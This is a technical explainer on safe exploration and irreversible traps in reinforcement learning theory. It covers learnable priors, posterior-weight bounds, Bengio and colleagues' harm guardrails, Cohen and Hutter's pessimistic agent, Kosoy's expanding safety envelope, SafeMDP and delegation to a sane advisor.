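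Suppose the site must first choose between headlines A and B, one of which puts readers off for good. It then shows C or D to every later visitor. After the right opening, the better of C and D gets clicks from 60% of visitors and the other from 40%. After the wrong one, the rates are 30% and 20%. All four combinations of good opening and better later headline are equally probable. The site can find the better later headline at a loss that vanishes in the limit, but it has to guess the opening, so its long-run reward is (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. The same mixture can be divided in several ways:

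| Hypotheses | Average best reward as γ → 1 | Bayesian regret as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| "A is the good opening" and "B is the good opening" | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| "C is better" and "D is better", with a coin for the opening | 0.45 | 0 |
| One hypothesis with both coins inside | 0.45 | 0 |

In the third row, the prior is learnable. The site learns which later headline is better, and the rate at which its regret falls reflects how many visitors it needs to find out. Kosoy wants a measure of this kind, called *sample complexity*, that still makes sense when traps exist. She expects a mixture will typically have many learnable divisions, each representing some of the information an agent can acquire.

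The last row shows that learnability alone is too weak a requirement. Any mixture becomes learnable if it is treated as a single hypothesis, but then the agent has nothing to learn. A useful division of the prior has to separate as much of the learnable information as possible. Redividing the prior also doesn't make the agent any safer. The site still has a 50% chance of putting its readers off, but that loss now lowers the comparator instead of counting as regret. Kosoy treats the need for a certificate of safety as a separate problem.

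### Should the theory give up regret bounds?

Taylor's simpler conclusion from heaven and hell was to give up asymptotic optimality and maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. She thought asymptotic optimality could apply to bounded optimisation problems but not to steering a civilisation. She accepted that it is hard to specify the right prior directly, and that learning theory might help people choose one. But she didn't expect the theory to produce an algorithm she would trust with big decisions.

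Kosoy agreed that one could study algorithms that approach Bayes-optimality without any regret bound, but she objected that this leaves out part of what intelligence is. In her view, an intelligent agent does well in the world it is actually in, and a theory should make that more than a coincidence. She pointed out that people who fear an unfriendly AI expect it to kill them in this universe, not just on average over many possible ones. She also thought it would be easier to explain why intelligent agents outcompete instinctive ones if intelligence works in most environments.

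Taylor answered that evolution removes the coincidence. Evolution tries many priors, and there are plenty of simple ones to try, so the animals that survive have priors that suit this world. They could be running something like AIXI, with no guarantee of doing well in other worlds. But Taylor conceded that this explains only how animals got good priors, not why a simple prior that works well in our universe exists at all. An agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing physics, if physics is simple enough, but she saw no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

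Taylor's answer is also less useful for designing a new agent. Evolution could eliminate bad priors because the animals that had them died while others survived. A designer whose agent could do irreversible damage to everyone has to choose the prior without that kind of trial and error.

Kosoy suggested building some optimism into the prior itself. Her proposal starts from an unbiased prior ξ₀ and shifts weight towards environments in which the agent does well:

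$$\xi(\mu)\ \propto\ \xi_0(\mu)\,e^{-\beta\,\bar R_\gamma(\pi_\xi,\mu)}.$$

Here β sets the strength of the optimism, and π_ξ is a slightly noisy version of the Bayes-optimal policy for the prior ξ. The prior and the policy determine each other, so a solution is a mutually consistent pair.

Taylor called this a hack. The agent would assume the world is good to it "in a magical fashion", when it should expect the world to be favourable in the specific ways its knowledge supports. She compared this to assuming that things tend to end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity.

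The formula supports her claim in the heaven-and-hell example. With equal starting weights, β = 5 and almost no noise, one solution gives A-good a probability of about 0.993 and opens with A. Opening with A has almost no regret in A-good and almost the maximum in B-good, so the belief and the policy support each other. The mirror image, which gives B-good the same probability and opens with B, is also a solution.

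## Guarantees that weaken with prior probability

No agent can do well in both arrangements of heaven and hell. But a theorist can still prove a separate bound for each environment, with stronger bounds for environments that have higher prior probability.

### Dividing the average by the weight

Because regret is never negative, an agent whose Bayesian regret is at most ε has regret of at most ε/w in any environment with prior weight w.

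For example, if A-good has a weight of 0.99 and B-good has a weight of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal site opens with headline A and has a normalised Bayesian regret of 0.01. The bound is about 0.0101 in A-good and 1 in B-good. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, and the site does lose everything in B-good.

The same reasoning limits the total weight of the environments in which the agent does badly. If ε is 0.01, the environments with regret of 1/2 or more have a total weight of at most 0.02. This bound is reassuring only if one trusts the prior enough to bet that the actual environment isn't among them.

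With N equally probable hypotheses, w is 1/N and the regret in each is at most Nε. Kosoy uses this step to turn a bound on average regret into a worst-case bound, for an agent that can delegate decisions. For example, if the average regret over 100 hypotheses is 0.001, the regret in each is at most 0.1. If A-good and B-good are equally probable, the lowest possible average regret is 1/2, so the bound on the regret in each is 1.

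### How far the weight of the truth can fall

A safety guarantee needs a limit on how strongly the agent can come to disbelieve the true environment μ. Write w_t for the weight of μ after t observations, and ξ for the Bayes mixture. If the next observation is o, Bayes' rule gives w_{t+1} = w_t μ(o)/ξ(o), where both probabilities depend on the history and the latest action. Since μ generates the observation,

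$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\Big]=\sum_{o:\,\mu(o)>0}\mu(o)\,\frac{\xi(o)}{w_t\,\mu(o)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{w_t}.$$

So 1/w_t never rises in expectation. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare 1/w_t to a share price. If a k-fold rise were more likely than 1/k, a trader could buy at the start, sell after the rise and expect a profit from a share that doesn't gain value on average. Setting k = 1/α gives

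$$\Pr_\mu\big[\,w_t\le \alpha w\ \text{ for some } t\,\big]\le\alpha.$$

If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and α is 0.05, its posterior weight stays above 0.0005 for the entire run with probability at least 95%. This holds for every policy, because the probabilities of the agent's actions cancel out of Bayes' rule.

The inequality cannot be tightened much. Bengio and colleagues describe a case with two hypotheses. The first observation is 1 with probability 0.05 under the true hypothesis and with certainty under the alternative. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities to all later observations. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.01, there is a 5% chance that its posterior probability drops to about 0.000505 after the first observation and stays there forever.

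### A veto for every plausible hypothesis

Suppose a designer believes that the true environment has a prior weight of at least w. She sets a threshold of αw, and the agent refuses any action that is a trap action under at least one hypothesis whose posterior weight is above the threshold. With probability at least 1−α, the true environment's posterior weight stays above the threshold, so the agent never takes a real trap action, even if it never finds out which hypothesis is true. At a threshold of 0.0005, fewer than 2,000 hypotheses can be above the threshold at once, because the weights sum to 1.

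An agent this safe can miss almost everything it might have gained. If the site may be in either A-good or B-good, the rule forbids both headlines, so someone else has to choose. If the site also has the safe headline S, worth 1/2 per visitor, it can show that. But if U-good has a weight of 0.99 and U-bad 0.01, the site never tests the headline U, because showing S reveals nothing about U and the weight of U-bad stays at 0.01, twenty times the threshold. The site's Bayesian regret is 0.495, compared with 0.005 for a Bayes-optimal site, which tests U at once. A threshold above 0.01 would let the site test U but would leave it unprotected in U-bad.

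The veto can lapse if the site has a safe way to learn. Suppose each visitor to S also gives a clue about U that is right with probability 0.6. The veto then lapses once favourable clues outnumber unfavourable ones by eight. In U-good, this takes 40 visitors on average. In U-bad, the probability that it ever happens is (2/3)^8, or about 3.9%, which is within the promised 5%.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

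Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build a complete agent on a similar principle. At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β = 0.95, it keeps the first three. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among the hypotheses it kept, the set M_t^β:

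$$\pi_t^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Any hypothesis with a weight above 1−β is always in this set, so 1−β plays the part of the veto threshold.

The agent can also defer to an advisor. It does so whenever its worst-case value is 0, and sometimes when the advisor would earn much more under a randomly drawn hypothesis.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment identical to the true one until E happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. As long as E hasn't happened, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so their weights keep a constant ratio c_E. By the posterior-weight inequality, the weight of μ_E therefore probably stays above 1−β. While it does, any policy that brings about E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either finds a better policy or, if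 every policy has a worst case of 0, defers. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is thus at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

One choice of β works for every event E whose c_E is large enough, because each case relies on the same fact about the weight of μ. Designers therefore don't have to define E or even think of it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01, describing E takes ten extra bits, and the prior halves the weight for each bit. Then c_E is about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.9999995.

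The theorem applies to every unprecedented event, whether good or bad. Showing U for the first time is unprecedented in both U-good and U-bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic site leaves it to the advisor in both. If the advisor never shows U, the site never will either.

The agent can still improve on its advisor in familiar situations. In one example, the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at any level of pessimism, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. More generally, its value in the limit is at least the advisor's, and its probability of deferring goes to 0. Both values are measured from the agent's current history, so this result alone does not rule out an earlier disaster. It also gives no rate of convergence. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help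 Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, therefore class it as a safety result without a regret bound on reward.

These proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The true environment and the advisor's policy both have positive prior weight.
- The class of hypotheses contains μ_E for every event E that the theorem covers, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every environment within certain limits on computing time and memory.
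- Actual rewards always exceed some positive minimum, although the agent considers a reward of 0 possible.
- The advisor can be trusted not to cause the catastrophe, since the theorem restricts only the agent's own actions.

Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for large classes.

The 2024 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* applies the same pessimism to an agent that must stay close to a trusted person's behaviour. An agent that averages over its models of the person avoids only what it knows the person would never do, while one that uses a pessimistic set of models avoids anything the person "might never do". This second approach requires the designer to let the agent decline to act.

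### Bounding the probability of harm

A trap veto either blocks an action or allows it, but most actions carry some risk. Bengio and colleagues let each hypothesis assign a probability of harm to a proposed action and ask how to bound the probability under the true hypothesis. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1, so the posterior eventually gives a good estimate of that probability. An agent can't rely on this because its observations depend on its actions.

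For the general case they prove two bounds, each of which holds at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. The weaker bound is calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by its harm probability, taking the largest product, and dividing it by δw. The true probability of harm is at most the result. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, dividing by δw multiplies the largest product by 2,000, so one hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.5 is enough to raise the bound to 1.

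The stronger bound is the highest harm probability in a set of plausible hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more probable ones. If α is below δw, the true hypothesis probably never leaves the set. In the same example, a hypothesis with a harm probability of 0.5 raises this bound only to 0.5.

A *guardrail* based on this bound blocks any action whose bound exceeds a limit C. For the untested headline U, the average probability of harm is 0.01, so a guardrail that used the average with C = 0.1 would allow the test. The cautious bound is 1, because U-bad is in the set, so a guardrail that uses this bound blocks the test.

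Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated ten-armed bandit that explodes, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeds a certain level. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous. The agent starts with equal weights on 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious. At higher values, the bound still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the bound was usually too low.

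Small risks also accumulate. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a combined risk of about 93%. To keep the combined risk below 5% over 10,000 actions, C would have to be about 0.000005.

### Later versions

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with an ordinary average over a pessimistic prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L. Suppose L is 99, the agent earns 0.5 per step, and an untested action would lead to either 1 or −99 forever. The agent will try the action only if the probability of −99 is below 0.5%. If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or lower, an advisor takes over. Advisors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, but they do so less and less often.

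They prove that, under suitable conditions, the agent's own policy never triggers a simple unprecedented event before an advisor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, theirs doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment. They also bound the agent's total squared shortfall against its best advisor, measured from the agent's current history. This bound grows roughly as T^(2/3) and depends on the prior weight w only through ln(1/w). For an environment with a weight of 2^(−100), ln(1/w) is about 69, whereas the factor of 1/w in the ε/w bound is about 10^30.

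The logarithm appears because the mixture gives every history at least w times its true probability, which limits the agent's total prediction error on what it observes to about ln(1/w). This limit doesn't cover actions that nobody takes, so the bound compares the agent with advisors rather than with the best policy. The constants are also large. At L = 99, one term alone is 60,000 T^(2/3), so the bound guarantees nothing for the first 200 trillion steps.

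*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too far above the odds if the predictor stayed silent. Its theorem addresses whether training is likely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. The theorem measures harm under the Bayesian posterior, not in the actual environment, so it doesn't cover mistakes due to missing data. A predictor that gives U a 1% chance of ruin would be honest by this standard even in U-bad.

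### Who chooses the prior

A fixed threshold of 0.0005 gives very different protection depending on how much weight the prior happens to put on the truth.

| Prior weight of the true environment | Probability that its veto ever lapses, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0005 or less | No guarantee |

The designer can't tell which row applies without knowing the true environment. She can move weight towards dangerous hypotheses or lower the threshold, but either change will make the agent refuse more harmless actions.

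### A truth outside the class

If the true environment has zero prior weight, the inequality doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 90%, each toss changes the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of 9, so a lead of four heads leaves the tails hypothesis with a weight of about 0.00015. A fair coin produces such leads in both directions infinitely often, so the agent becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles. With a threshold of 0.0005, any veto that depends on one of the two hypotheses lapses repeatedly.

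In a complex world, it is hard to include the truth among the agent's hypotheses, because a single hypothesis has to predict everything the agent observes, including details irrelevant to harm. Bengio and colleagues say that finding bounds that need only partial explanations is an open problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents whose hypotheses can leave some probabilities unspecified, and which maximise their guaranteed value over everything a hypothesis allows. Such hypotheses make it easier to include the truth, but they don't make it easier for the agent to give up a safe option. If a hypothesis allows both U-good and U-bad, the site is guaranteed 1/2 from S and nothing from U, so it stays with S.

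### Tiny weights under universal priors

Under a universal prior, such as AIXI's, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 2^(−100). For that environment to keep its veto with 95% probability, the threshold must be about 4 × 10^(−32).

At that threshold, learning makes the agent more timid. Suppose the weight of the true environment has risen to 1/2. For any untried action, there is another hypothesis that matches the true environment except that this action leads to hell. If the difference takes k extra bits to describe, that hypothesis has a weight of about 2^(−k)/2, which can't fall relative to the true environment's weight until someone tries the action. This weight is above the threshold for every k up to 103. The agent therefore refuses any untried action that it can single out in about a hundred bits, even though it has identified the true environment as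 well as its observations allow.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act for a long initial period and then treating the posterior as a new prior. If this raises the weight of the true hypothesis to 1/2, the threshold can rise to 0.025, and only hypotheses with k of 4 or less can still block an action.

But this remedy fails if the true environment contains a trap that the advisor always avoids. Suppose the trap takes 20 bits to describe. A simpler hypothesis without the trap then starts with about a million times as much weight as the true one. Both hypotheses predict the advisor's observations equally well, so the true one's weight stays below about one in a million however long the advisor acts.

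## Exploring outward from actions known to be safe

If each visitor to the safe headline S also gives a clue about the untested headline U, the site can learn whether U is safe by showing S. A learner could repeat this, using each newly discovered safe action to look for more, so it would need to know only a few safe actions at the start.

### Kosoy's expanding safety envelope

Kosoy calls her version of this idea the *expanding safety envelope*. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which is an MDP with the same finite set of states. Under each hypothesis, the designer labels some of the actions in each state as safe. The labels have to meet two conditions:

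- A labelled action is never a trap action under that hypothesis.
- In every state, at least one labelled action is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. An agent that knew the true hypothesis could therefore keep to labelled actions without losing anything.

The agent then proceeds in rounds:

1. It finds the actions that every remaining hypothesis labels as safe.
2. It chooses among these actions at random until it settles into a group of states that it never leaves, and learns how its actions work there.
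3. It discards every hypothesis that gives different transition probabilities for those actions.
4. With fewer hypotheses left, they may agree on more safe actions. If so, the agent starts another round with the larger set. Otherwise it stops.

The procedure fails if the agent reaches a state in which the remaining hypotheses agree on no safe action.

### A robot with four rooms

Suppose a robot is in a building with a hall, a porch, a workshop and a vault. It gets a reward of 0.5 per step in the hall and on the porch. It doesn't know whether its wheels grip the floor or slip. An attempt to move between the hall and the porch succeeds 90% of the time if the wheels grip and 50% of the time if they slip. If the attempt fails, the robot stays where it is.

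A ramp leads from the porch down to the workshop. If the wheels grip, the robot can earn 0.8 per step in the workshop and drive back up at any time. If they slip, it earns nothing there and can never leave. The vault opens off the hall, and its door locks permanently once the robot enters. The robot earns 1 per step inside if the vault has power and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing outside the vault depends on whether the vault has power.

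All four hypotheses label moving between the hall and the porch as safe, so the robot starts by going back and forth. Suppose it makes 100 attempts and concludes that its wheels grip if more than 70 succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, its chance of error is then at most about 0.03%. (Kosoy's idealised agent learns the probabilities exactly.) If the wheels grip, the remaining hypotheses all label the ramp as safe, and the robot can add the workshop. But it learns nothing there about the vault, so the next round adds nothing.

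| Wheels | Vault | Rooms the robot can use | Best reward per step in those rooms | Best reward per step overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | Power | Hall, porch, workshop | 0.8 | 1 |
| Grip | No power | Hall, porch, workshop | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slip | Power | Hall, porch | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slip | No power | Hall, porch | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth column gives the comparator that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes for this approach, which is the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent can discover.

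### What a computer can check in advance

Deciding whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard in general. Kosoy sketches a test for the safety envelope that runs in time polynomial in the numbers of states and hypotheses. The test determines whether the procedure will fail and whether it will discover enough safe actions for an optimal policy.

The test is efficient because the agent explores at random within a fixed set of actions, so there is no exploration plan to search for. Under any one hypothesis, the groups of states where the agent might settle in the first round don't overlap, so there are at most as many groups as states. In later rounds, an agent that reaches one state in such a group can add the whole group, so the number of cases stays just as small.

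Kosoy left open what regret bounds hold when the procedure succeeds, and asked what to do when it fails for the full list of hypotheses. The designer could drop hypotheses until the procedure works, keeping as much prior probability as possible. If the vault has power with probability 99%, dropping the two hypotheses in which it has no power lets the robot enter. The robot then earns 1 per step with probability 99% and 0 otherwise. Kosoy speculated that finding the best subset to keep may be infeasible, but that finding one nearly as good may be feasible. She would also want the agent to keep avoiding other traps if it falls into one because the designer dropped a hypothesis.

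A more basic difficulty is that rich priors include hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen but make its next untried action a trap, so the hypotheses may never all agree that a new action is safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that discovery can then be approximate at best. As a weaker goal, it suggests that whenever the agent's beliefs come close to a prior for which the procedure works, the agent's performance from then on should have a corresponding lower bound.

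### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return to a home state. The agent has a probability distribution over MDPs. It explores until a random recall time, then switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy gets the agent home with probability at least δ.

They define safety for policies because the safety of an action can depend on how often the agent takes it. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 5% chance of breaking the robot. A robot that performs it four times before being recalled has an 81% chance of returning, but a fifth time lowers that to 77%. If δ = 0.8, a safe policy can therefore include four attempts but not five. Kosoy's labels would exclude the manoeuvre from the start if the robot had a harmless alternative.

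The robot also has to know which way leads home, not just that one exists. For example, the way back might be through either the upper or the lower door, with the wrong door being a trap. Averaging over the possibilities hides this kind of danger. If a door is equally likely to always open or never open, on average it looks like one that opens half the time, so a robot that keeps trying seems certain to get through.

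Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. It plans with the average transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move, which gives a lower bound on the probability of getting home. It first finds a return policy with a high lower bound, then the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above δ. The stricter condition makes the algorithm overly cautious. In one small grid world, it estimated a 20% risk of getting stuck as 40%.

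In a simulation of a Mars rover, the constraint made exploration more productive. Without it, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and the entropy of its height map, which measures its uncertainty about the terrain, fell by 3,214 over 15,000 steps. With the constraint, the entropy fell by 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and by 35,975 at δ = 0.7.

The probability δ is an average over the agent's beliefs, so it offers little protection if those beliefs are badly wrong. The method also has no regret guarantee. At δ = 0.8, it would stop the robot from going straight into the vault even if the robot knew the vault had power, because the robot could never come home.

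An agent can also try to learn from experience which actions are reversible. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a model to put pairs of events in chronological order. If one event always comes before the other, the actions between them are probably irreversible. The method requires no prior knowledge of the environment, and in some synthetic tasks it produced policies that never failed. But to learn that a broken vase stays broken, the model needs training data in which vases break, so the method suits a simulator better than a first attempt in the real world.

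### When similar places are similarly safe

An agent can judge whether a state is safe before visiting it if safety varies smoothly between states. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the agent knows where each action leads but not how safe each state is. A state is safe if its safety value is at least h, and this value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The agent starts in a set of safe states and can travel between any two of them without leaving the set.

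Their algorithm, SafeMDP, uses noisy measurements to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the safety value of each state. It classifies a state s as safe if some state s′ already in its safe set satisfies

$$\ell(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h,$$

where ℓ is the lower bound and d is the distance between the states. For example, if h = 0, L is 1 per metre and ℓ(s′) = 3, every state within three metres of s′ is safe. Before the agent enters a new state, it must also have a safe route there and a safe route back. It then goes to the most uncertain of the accessible states whose measurement might enlarge the safe set.

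With a probability that the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state that any algorithm with the same measurement accuracy could certify as safe from the same start. The theorem also gives an upper limit on the number of measurements, which grows with the size of the safe region and the required accuracy.

The agent may never reach some safe states. Suppose a state at the edge of the known region has a value of 0.8 and its neighbour is one metre away. The neighbour's value could be as low as −0.2, so the agent doesn't enter it, even if its true value is 0.9. Smoothness doesn't help with heaven and hell either, because the site has no safe headline similar enough to A or B to learn from.

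Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. With SafeMDP, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. When they removed the requirement for a route back, the rover soon got stuck. When they removed the safety limit instead, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. The experiment used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires, and its safety target applied to each step rather than the whole run, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

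### Learning when to abstain

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no advisor but can always decline to act (*abstain*). At each step it receives an input x, a list of n numbers, and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or *commits* to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. The distance of x from the origin represents how unfamiliar the input is. Committing is beneficial at the origin, and its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

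The agent abstains on every input outside a trusted region with a radius of about ln T, where T is the number of steps. It divides the region into small cells and keeps committing in each one until it has strong evidence that committing there does harm. With one-dimensional inputs and T = 10,000, the radius is about 9.2 and there are about 400 cells. If L = 1, the agent loses little more than 9 on average from a single mistake inside the region, which it can tolerate over 10,000 steps.

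For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr\big[\|x\|\ge\ln T\big],$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region, and the second covers abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear, because the radius grows with T and eventually takes in all but a vanishing share of inputs.

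The bound can be weak in practice. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T. If inputs are one-dimensional, L + σ² = 1 and all other constants are ignored, the first term alone exceeds T until about 25 million steps. If the probability of an input at distance R or more falls only as 1/R, the second term is still 7% of T after a million steps.

The guarantee fails if every input is far from the origin. Suppose L = 1 and all inputs lie at distance T. Committing might earn 1 every time or 1−T every time. The agent learns nothing until it commits, so its probability q of ever committing is the same in both cases. Its regret is at least (1−q)T if committing is beneficial and at least q(T−1) if it is harmful. These bounds add up to at least T−1, so the agent's regret is linear in T in at least one of the cases.

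Liaw and Plaut also show that some caution is necessary. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, an agent that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret under some reward function.

Liaw and Plaut's trusted region doesn't expand as Kosoy's envelope does. The horizon fixes its size in advance, and good results at its edge don't enlarge it, although Liaw and Plaut suggest allowing this as an improvement. Their model also contains no traps, because no mistake is irreparable at every horizon. A loss of 99 ruins a run of 100 steps but hardly matters in a run of a million.

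### Optimism where doubt is cheap

UCRL2 is optimistic about untried actions, which suits environments where mistakes can be undone. But pessimism about every untried action can stop an agent from learning at all. Kosoy proposes optimism when the agent can resolve its uncertainty with little loss, and pessimism when resolving it would require a large loss.

SafeMDP already works roughly this way. It uses lower bounds on safety to decide where the agent may go and upper bounds to decide which of those places are worth measuring. When uncertain, Liaw and Plaut's agent assumes the best about each cell inside the trusted region, but not about inputs outside it.

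Kosoy suggests that the rule might be a good enough approximation to Bayes-optimal behaviour, though she doesn't claim it is Bayes-optimal. She would also apply it to quasi-traps, mistakes that take a very long time to undo. If an agent could recognise and avoid these mistakes, its regret bound might no longer depend on the worst one possible. She hopes that this would also let agents learn within a single episode, but neither result has been proved yet.

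An agent can follow the rule only if it already knows which doubts are safe to resolve. The robot can practise between the hall and the porch because its designer supplied labels that make this safe under every hypothesis. SafeMDP needs a limit on how quickly safety can change, and if that limit is set too low, the agent may enter an unsafe state.

### When the best policy lies outside the envelope

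If the robot's wheels grip and the vault has power, the robot earns 0.8 per step in the workshop, while the best policy overall earns 1 per step in the vault. The robot's normalised regret is 0 against the best policy built from discoverable safe actions. Against the best policy overall, it tends to 0.2, and running the robot for longer won't reduce it.

The comparator also becomes easier to match if fewer actions are known to be safe at the start. Suppose the designer labels only "stay in the hall" as safe there. The robot then never tests its wheels or finds the workshop, so it earns 0.5 per step forever and still has no regret against its comparator. How demanding such a guarantee is therefore depends on the initial safe set and what the agent can learn from it.

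The robot can't learn whether the vault has power by exploring more inside the envelope. It has to take the risk, give up the possible gain or get the information from someone who already has it.

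## Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

The robot's designer, or someone she knows, may know whether the vault has power. The designer could try to write this knowledge into the robot's hypotheses, but Kosoy points out that human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. Kosoy prefers to let a person take part in the learning, in a setting she calls *delegative reinforcement learning*.

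Besides its ordinary actions, the agent has one called *delegation*, which hands the current decision to an advisor. The advisor picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees the chosen action and the resulting state, and can act for itself again on the next step. Others had studied this arrangement under the name "ask for help", but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for it.

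### The sane advisor

For a given MDP, an advisor is *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes a trap action.
- With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1.

A sane advisor can still perform poorly. In the original two-headline bandit, no action is a trap, so an advisor who tosses a coin for every visitor is ε-sane for every ε below 1/2. A site that always delegates to this advisor has a normalised regret of 0.1 forever. A sane advisor may also enter quasi-traps, since the definition forbids only trap actions.

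The agent therefore has to do better than its advisor. Kosoy compares the agent's performance with that of the best policy for the true environment, followed from the start. Plaut and colleagues later compared the agent's performance with the advisor's instead.

### When the agent asks

The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses. Each one describes both the environment's transition probabilities and the advisor's policy, and the advisor it describes is ε-sane for that environment. All the hypotheses share the same states, actions and rewards. For each hypothesis, the agent works out an optimal policy made up of actions that the advisor would take with probability above ε. It then proceeds as follows:

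1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and keeps it for an interval of m steps.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that the optimal policy for this hypothesis recommends.
3. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action in that state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any action by the advisor.
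5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, or delegates if no action passes.

This test works because a sane advisor's actions are safe to copy. Suppose the advisor takes some action in the hall. Bayes' rule eliminates every hypothesis that gave this observation a probability of 0, leaving only those under which the advisor sometimes takes this action there. If the true hypothesis is among them, the action isn't a trap. The advisor's actions thus provide the safety labels that the designer must supply for Kosoy's expanding safety envelope.

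An action can also pass the test before the agent has seen the advisor take it. In the bandit with the coin-tossing advisor, the advisor sometimes shows each headline under every hypothesis, so the site never has to ask the advisor.

When the agent delegates while following a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a probability of at least η and gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking the recommended action. Under at least one other hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, the advisor never takes that action. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the agent is no longer following a hypothesis, it delegates only when no action passes the test, so whatever the advisor does eliminates at least one hypothesis.

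Kosoy measures this evidence by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which starts at ln N and can't fall below 0. Each delegation reduces it by at least about 0.37ηε on average when ε is small. As long as the agent doesn't discard the truth, the expected number of delegations over the whole infinite run is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\big)}.$$

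With two hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is about 1,800.

The threshold η keeps the number of queries to the advisor finite. Without it, the agent could still have to ask about a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion, and it would learn almost nothing from the answer. Discarding unlikely hypotheses is a calculated risk, because one of them may be true.

### Heaven and hell with one question

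A sane advisor always opens with headline A in A-good and with B in B-good, because the other headline is a trap action. Suppose the site draws the hypothesis A-good, under which it should show A. The advisor would never show A under B-good, so the site delegates. If the advisor shows A, the site is in heaven and can rule out B-good.

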